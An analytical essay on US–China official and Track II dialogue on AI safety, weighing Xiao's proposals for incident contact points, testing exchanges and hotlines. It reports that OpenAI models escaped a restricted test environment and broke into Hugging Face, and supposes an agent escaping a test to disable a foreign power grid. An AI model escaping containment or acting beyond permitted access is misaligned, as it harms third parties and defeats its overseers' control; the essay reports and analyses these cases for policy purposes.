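American analysts tend to blame the talks' lack of progress on the choice of delegates. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts, and that the talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". MacCarthy and Schonander gave the same account and added that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. Geopolitechs judged from the makeup of the Chinese delegation that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of US–China relations, with AI safety secondary.

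The official lists support a milder version of this. China's delegation included the agencies that regulate its AI industry, and the two Americans in charge were national security and foreign policy officials. The difference was clearer among the leaders, as a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led China's delegation.

Ryan Hass of Brookings blamed poor preparation, calling the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings podcast and saying that each side expected a different agenda. Yet China-US Focus reported that months of preparation had gone into it. Both accounts could be true if officials spent those months arranging the meeting without agreeing on its purpose.

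Xiao's explanation and the American ones are compatible. If Beijing thinks AI safety cannot be separated from sanctions, it will send a diplomat who can talk about both. But the two kinds of explanation lead to different remedies. Governments can fix a delegation list or an agenda in a few weeks, while rebuilding trust may take many years. It would have made sense to try a better-prepared second meeting before concluding that distrust was the obstacle, but the Biden administration never held one.

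### Official dialogue after Geneva

The nuclear statement followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi said in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI Safety in China newsletter credited the Geneva talks with producing it, but MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that each government had adopted the policy for its own reasons and that only the timing and setting of the announcement were negotiated. The talks may have helped, but the United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, and Harjani noted that in early May 2024, before the delegations met, a US official had publicly urged China to match it.

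Official talks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said it could begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

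American critics of the Geneva talks had complained that trade got mixed up with safety, and MacCarthy and Schonander wanted export controls kept out of any new dialogue. Yet when officials resumed discussing AI, they did so in the same round of talks as tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Evidently the two governments didn't have to separate AI from trade to resume, and the link may even have helped, since both had other reasons to keep the trade talks going.

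During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

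Most of the substantive discussion was left for November. Chinese officials involved in the negotiations said that time had been short in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the social media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天). The commentary listed three likely topics: how to classify AI risks, which incidents the governments must report and how quickly, and how to bring other countries into the discussion. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to say when the meeting would take place or how senior the participants would be, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

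Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

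The two presidents met in Shenzhen as planned, but by early December there was no public sign that the November round had taken place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still had a caption describing the round as due that month. The round may have been delayed, as the first one was, or held quietly.

### From rebuilding trust to working without it

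Xiao's view of trust changed between 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 she called rebuilding a basic level of trust "the only way out", and in November she still called it "the only viable path forward". By March 2026 she thought it unrealistic to expect "strategic mutual trust" on AI, and proposed limited, technical cooperation that would not depend on it. The aim was "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

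The change is real but smaller than these phrases suggest. "Basic" trust is less demanding than "strategic" trust, so she could consistently give up on strategic trust and still want basic trust. Her practical suggestions also stayed much the same, and in both years she proposed exchanges on safety principles in less sensitive areas. But in 2025 she presented these exchanges as steps towards trust, and by 2026 she thought they were worth having even if trust never came. She explained the new view by saying that AI is uncertain, spreads quickly and can cause harm across borders, but all of that was equally true in 2025, and she has not said what changed her mind.

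Her September 2026 essay falls in between. It appeared in the American magazine Foreign Policy, according to the editor's note to its Chinese version, Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). The title refers to AI safety "despite mutual distrust", but Xiao wrote that progress in official talks would probably depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". She did not say how much confidence that is or how to recognise it.

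R. David Edelman, Xiao's American counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, thinks shared interests can be the main basis for cooperation. In the Brookings podcast he said that both governments fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorists with biological weapons, and an unintended war. He compared their position with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow sometimes managed to discuss their most important security interests. Xiao opened her April 2025 essay with a similar comparison, taken from the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, but drew the opposite conclusion. Edelman's conclusion is more convincing, because the superpowers negotiated arms control while still deeply hostile.

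The return of official talks in 2026 also supports Edelman, because trust had not recovered. Xiao wrote in September that strategic mistrust was growing. But the sense of danger had grown too. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the push for new talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Bessent warned that AI could be used to attack American banks, and the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to pose comparable risks soon. Each government then had a stronger reason to want the other to control its models, whatever it thought of the other's intentions.

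Still, interest may be enough to start talks but not to get much out of them. How much trust an agreement needs depends on what a government loses if the other side cheats. The nuclear statement needed very little, because keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons is sensible whatever the other side does. Exchanging general methods for testing models needs only a little more. An incident warning needs much more, at least of what Xiao calls credibility, because a government that thinks the warning is a trick may respond as if it were under attack.

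## The shared risks she thinks both countries can manage

Xiao's practical proposals begin with subjects that require little trust between the two governments. In her May 2026 essay *Beyond the AI Race*, she wrote that the key is to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". American and Chinese companies would keep competing to build better models, while officials and scientists from both countries would work together to prevent those models from causing disasters.

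In her November 2025 reply to Melanie Sisson, Xiao called the areas closed to cooperation "red lines". In arms control, the term more often means acts that a state must not commit. She asked both governments to name the closed areas and then stop widening them, while starting exchanges on less sensitive subjects. The commitment to stop widening them is the most useful part of her proposal, because scientists can't plan a joint project if either government may close the subject next year. But Xiao did not list the closed areas or say who would judge whether a government had widened them.

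Her colleague Sun Chenghao wrote in the CISS collection by Xiao and colleagues that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much openness soon. On military matters, he would build on principles the two governments have already endorsed and leave technical cooperation for later.

Risk and capability are hard to separate because a test of one is often a test of the other. To find out whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, evaluators have to measure how good it is at biology. Before the September 2026 talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television called in a post for a similar separation, between genuine security threats and mere technological competition. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, accepted this distinction as the right starting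 point and recommended a narrow joint definition of a genuine threat, though it conceded that a government can always find a reason to reject a definition.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

In September 2026 Xiao organised her agenda around three groups of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, meaning wider harms to society from the spread of AI. These are the groups used in the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2025 she had described the first group as malicious use in general, but now she narrowed it to misuse by "nonstate actors". That excludes governments' own uses of AI, which they would probably least like to discuss.

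Xiao called misuse "perhaps the most promising" area and suggested starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Her May 2026 essay on AI safety warned that small groups or even individuals might gain biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories. Neither government wants this or can prevent it alone. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from the same month, Kyle Chan of Brookings described the problem as "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker who can't get help from one country's models can try the other's. Weak safeguards in one country therefore make the other's less effective, regardless of relations between the two governments.

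Xiao's proposals are most detailed on cyberattacks. She proposes confidence-building measures (modest steps that make states less likely to misread each other) to reduce AI-enabled incidents affecting critical infrastructure. The two governments would agree on which categories of infrastructure to protect, and would explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They would also cooperate against fraud and deepfakes, and make their systems for labelling AI-generated material compatible.

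Some of these measures don't fit under misuse by non-state actors. Criminals will ignore a negative list that protects power stations, so it would mainly restrict the two governments' own hackers. That may be worth having, but it is much more sensitive than fighting fraud, and compliance is hard to check because states keep their cyber operations secret. Because the lists are voluntary, governments are more likely to accept them but can also ignore them later.

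Xiao proposed no specific measure against biological misuse. Chan's suggestions would fill part of this gap. He wants non-binding guidelines on how models should handle requests for help with cyber, chemical and biological tasks, and limited exchanges of information about attempted misuse, such as sample prompts, patterns of behaviour and types of attacker.

### Malfunctions of frontier models

Xiao sees room for the two countries to converge on how to evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), what testing to expect before release, how to classify risks and how to report incidents. A joint technical working group would meet regularly and compare experience as the models change.

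Some evidence suggests that the two countries' scientists could do this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Shanghai AI Lab developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's. Carnegie wants the official dialogue to start with common methods for such evaluations. Two laboratories could compare how well their tests catch a dangerous failure without sharing their models.

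MacCarthy and Schonander also favour technical exchange but would ask for less. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Carnegie's Matt Sheehan. Each country would describe its tests and safeguards without making its own precautions depend on the other's. Neither country could cheat, since the arrangement would involve no promises. But such an exchange would do little to stop a company from skipping tests because it fears a rival will release first. Xiao's "predeployment testing expectations" might help with that, but she did not say how firm they would be.

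In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from the two countries' long-running military talks about safety at sea that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. Xiao's working group would meet regularly, but her full agenda ranges from bioweapons to schooling. Separate groups for separate subjects would probably work better than one delegation trying to cover everything.

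### Children, jobs and education

Xiao's third group covers education, child protection, and AI's effects on employment. She thinks it may be the least politically sensitive of the three and therefore the easiest place to show goodwill. Sun similarly proposes that the two countries discuss retraining and education reform as automation threatens jobs.

Xiao considers misuse the most promising area for cooperation. Each country depends on the other's safeguards against it, so both have more to gain from working together. Talks about children and jobs are easier because they reveal few secrets and restrict no weapons. But each government can regulate chatbots for children or retrain workers without the other's help, so success there would be little evidence of how the two would handle a crisis. Officials might also fill their meetings with these easier subjects and count that as progress.

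The September agenda is much more concrete than the one from November 2025, when Xiao listed AI safety principles, best practices and capacity-building as suitable low-sensitivity subjects. An outsider could easily tell whether a working group had met, but could hardly tell whether two governments had carried out the November agenda. In between, her May 2026 essays proposed incident channels, discussions of safety testing, and exercises in which both sides would rehearse a system failure. They also suggested confidence-building on military AI. Her September agenda has no separate item on military AI, although the danger she worries about most could end in a military crisis.

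### When a failure looks like an attack

Xiao mainly fears that one government will mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack. AI systems can act faster than officials can investigate, and if the two governments already expect the worst of each other, an attack will seem the most likely explanation.

Suppose that a company in one country is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent gets out of the test and disables part of the other country's power grid. Nobody ordered this. Xiao proposes designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies of both governments, which could make a difference at several stages:

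| Stage | Without a contact point | With a contact point |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | Engineers cannot tell a fault from sabotage | Officials can ask whether the other government knows of an AI system out of control |
| Investigators trace the activity abroad | The foreign origin suggests a state attack | They can send the technical evidence to people who can look for the source |
| The other government learns of the problem | It may hear first through a public accusation or retaliation | It can find the company, order a shutdown and say what it knows |
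| Automated defences respond | Their response may look like a second attack | Each side can explain what its defences are doing |
| Leaders consider retaliation | They have to guess at intent | They have an explanation to check and a reason to wait |

A contact point would not prove that the explanation was true, since a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Lonergan (2026) pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September has no means of enforcement or verification. She judges it as a confidence-building measure, which can reduce the danger of accidental escalation without limiting what either side builds. The caller could make an honest warning more believable by giving technical details that help the victim stop the damage, because a government that had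 planned the damage would have little reason to share them.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Xiao's example of an unexpected failure is real, but she drew the wrong lesson from part of it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Xiao wrote that a Chinese model helped contain the agent, which she took as evidence that international cooperation is important.

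Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a smaller role for the Chinese model. The company first asked leading US models to analyse its records of the intrusion, but the requests were blocked by safeguards, which could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own servers, and the model helped staff work out what had happened. Nobody in China had to take part, because anyone can download the model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) treated the episode mainly as a commercial boost for Chinese open models. The episode is good evidence that open models can be useful to defenders, but it provides little evidence about whether governments can cooperate.

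The dates support Xiao's fear better. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the breach to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing could have called Washington on 16 July and reached officials who had no explanation. The call might still have started the search sooner, but Chinese leaders would have had to wait days with little more than a promise to investigate.

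### Sisson's and Jiang's military proposals

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, dealt more directly with military AI in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), described their proposals. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

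Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, which are close to Xiao's protected categories. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", for which the Track II glossaries would give the two governments a starting point.

These rules would make some accidents less likely, while Xiao's contact points would be useful mostly after one had happened. Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for that stage. He worries that one side's defensive AI will react to suspicious activity and the other side will retaliate before anyone understands what happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

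A military line might be too narrow, since the Hugging Face breach began in a private company's test. An article in Lawfare argued that crisis communications should also cover civilian frontier models. Xiao's contact points between "relevant agencies" could cover these models, but the governments would first have to choose the agencies. AsiaOne reported that the arms control department of China's foreign ministry handles AI, while several bodies share responsibility in Washington, including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals.

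### Whether anyone would answer

Xiao takes Cold War hotlines as a precedent. Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. The record between Washington and Beijing is much worse. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations, notes that calls went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft near Hainan. China also left the defence telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The link would also be too slow for many AI incidents, because calls require 48 hours' notice.

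Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames China's bureaucracy, in which lower-ranking officials do not want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which she said "may take days if not longer". Political anger is another obstacle. A former US diplomat recalled in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Pelosi's visit. An AI accident that damaged Chinese infrastructure could provoke the same anger just when Beijing most needed an explanation.

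Xiao does not discuss the unanswered calls. Her plan to start with agency contacts and build up to a crisis mechanism could help if officials got used to dealing with each other over minor incidents. But it does not solve the problem Freeman describes, because agency officials are the least able to speak without permission. To solve it, the two leaderships would have to authorise a few messages in advance, such as confirming that a warning has arrived or that an investigation has begun. They could then test the line regularly with harmless messages. The Center for American Progress still favours an "AI red phone" despite the mixed record, which seems right, since an unanswered line would do little harm as long as nobody took silence as proof of guilt.

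### Who knows, and what they can share

Even an official who answers may know nothing useful, because companies, universities and safety specialists hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". She wants governments to build up their own expertise and create more systematic channels to outside experts. For this, a contact point would need a current list of engineers who can identify and stop a system at any hour. Governments would also need to require companies to report serious failures to them quickly, or officials might have nothing to pass on.

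Sharing safety knowledge can also reveal capabilities. The Center for American Progress suggested that US officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face breach to show what losing control of an AI system might look like. That briefing could also reveal how good American models had become at breaking into computers. Xiao's rule of starting with less sensitive subjects helps somewhat, but she doesn't say how to share a test whose results are sensitive.

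The think tank wants both countries to publish their research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on keeping those systems under control, while US companies guard their other technology. American publication could be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use the research to make their own models safer. Safety research and commercial technology will sometimes overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. The two sides could also compare how they design tests for dangerous capabilities while keeping the detailed results to themselves.

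The experts who know most may also be afraid to take part. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and worry that a good-faith discussion could make later travel or academic exchanges harder. She recommends online platforms and meetings in third countries, which make frank conversation easier but cannot protect a researcher who later applies for a visa or has to explain the trip to an employer. Xiao does not propose it, but both governments could give participants written assurances that attending would not count against them.
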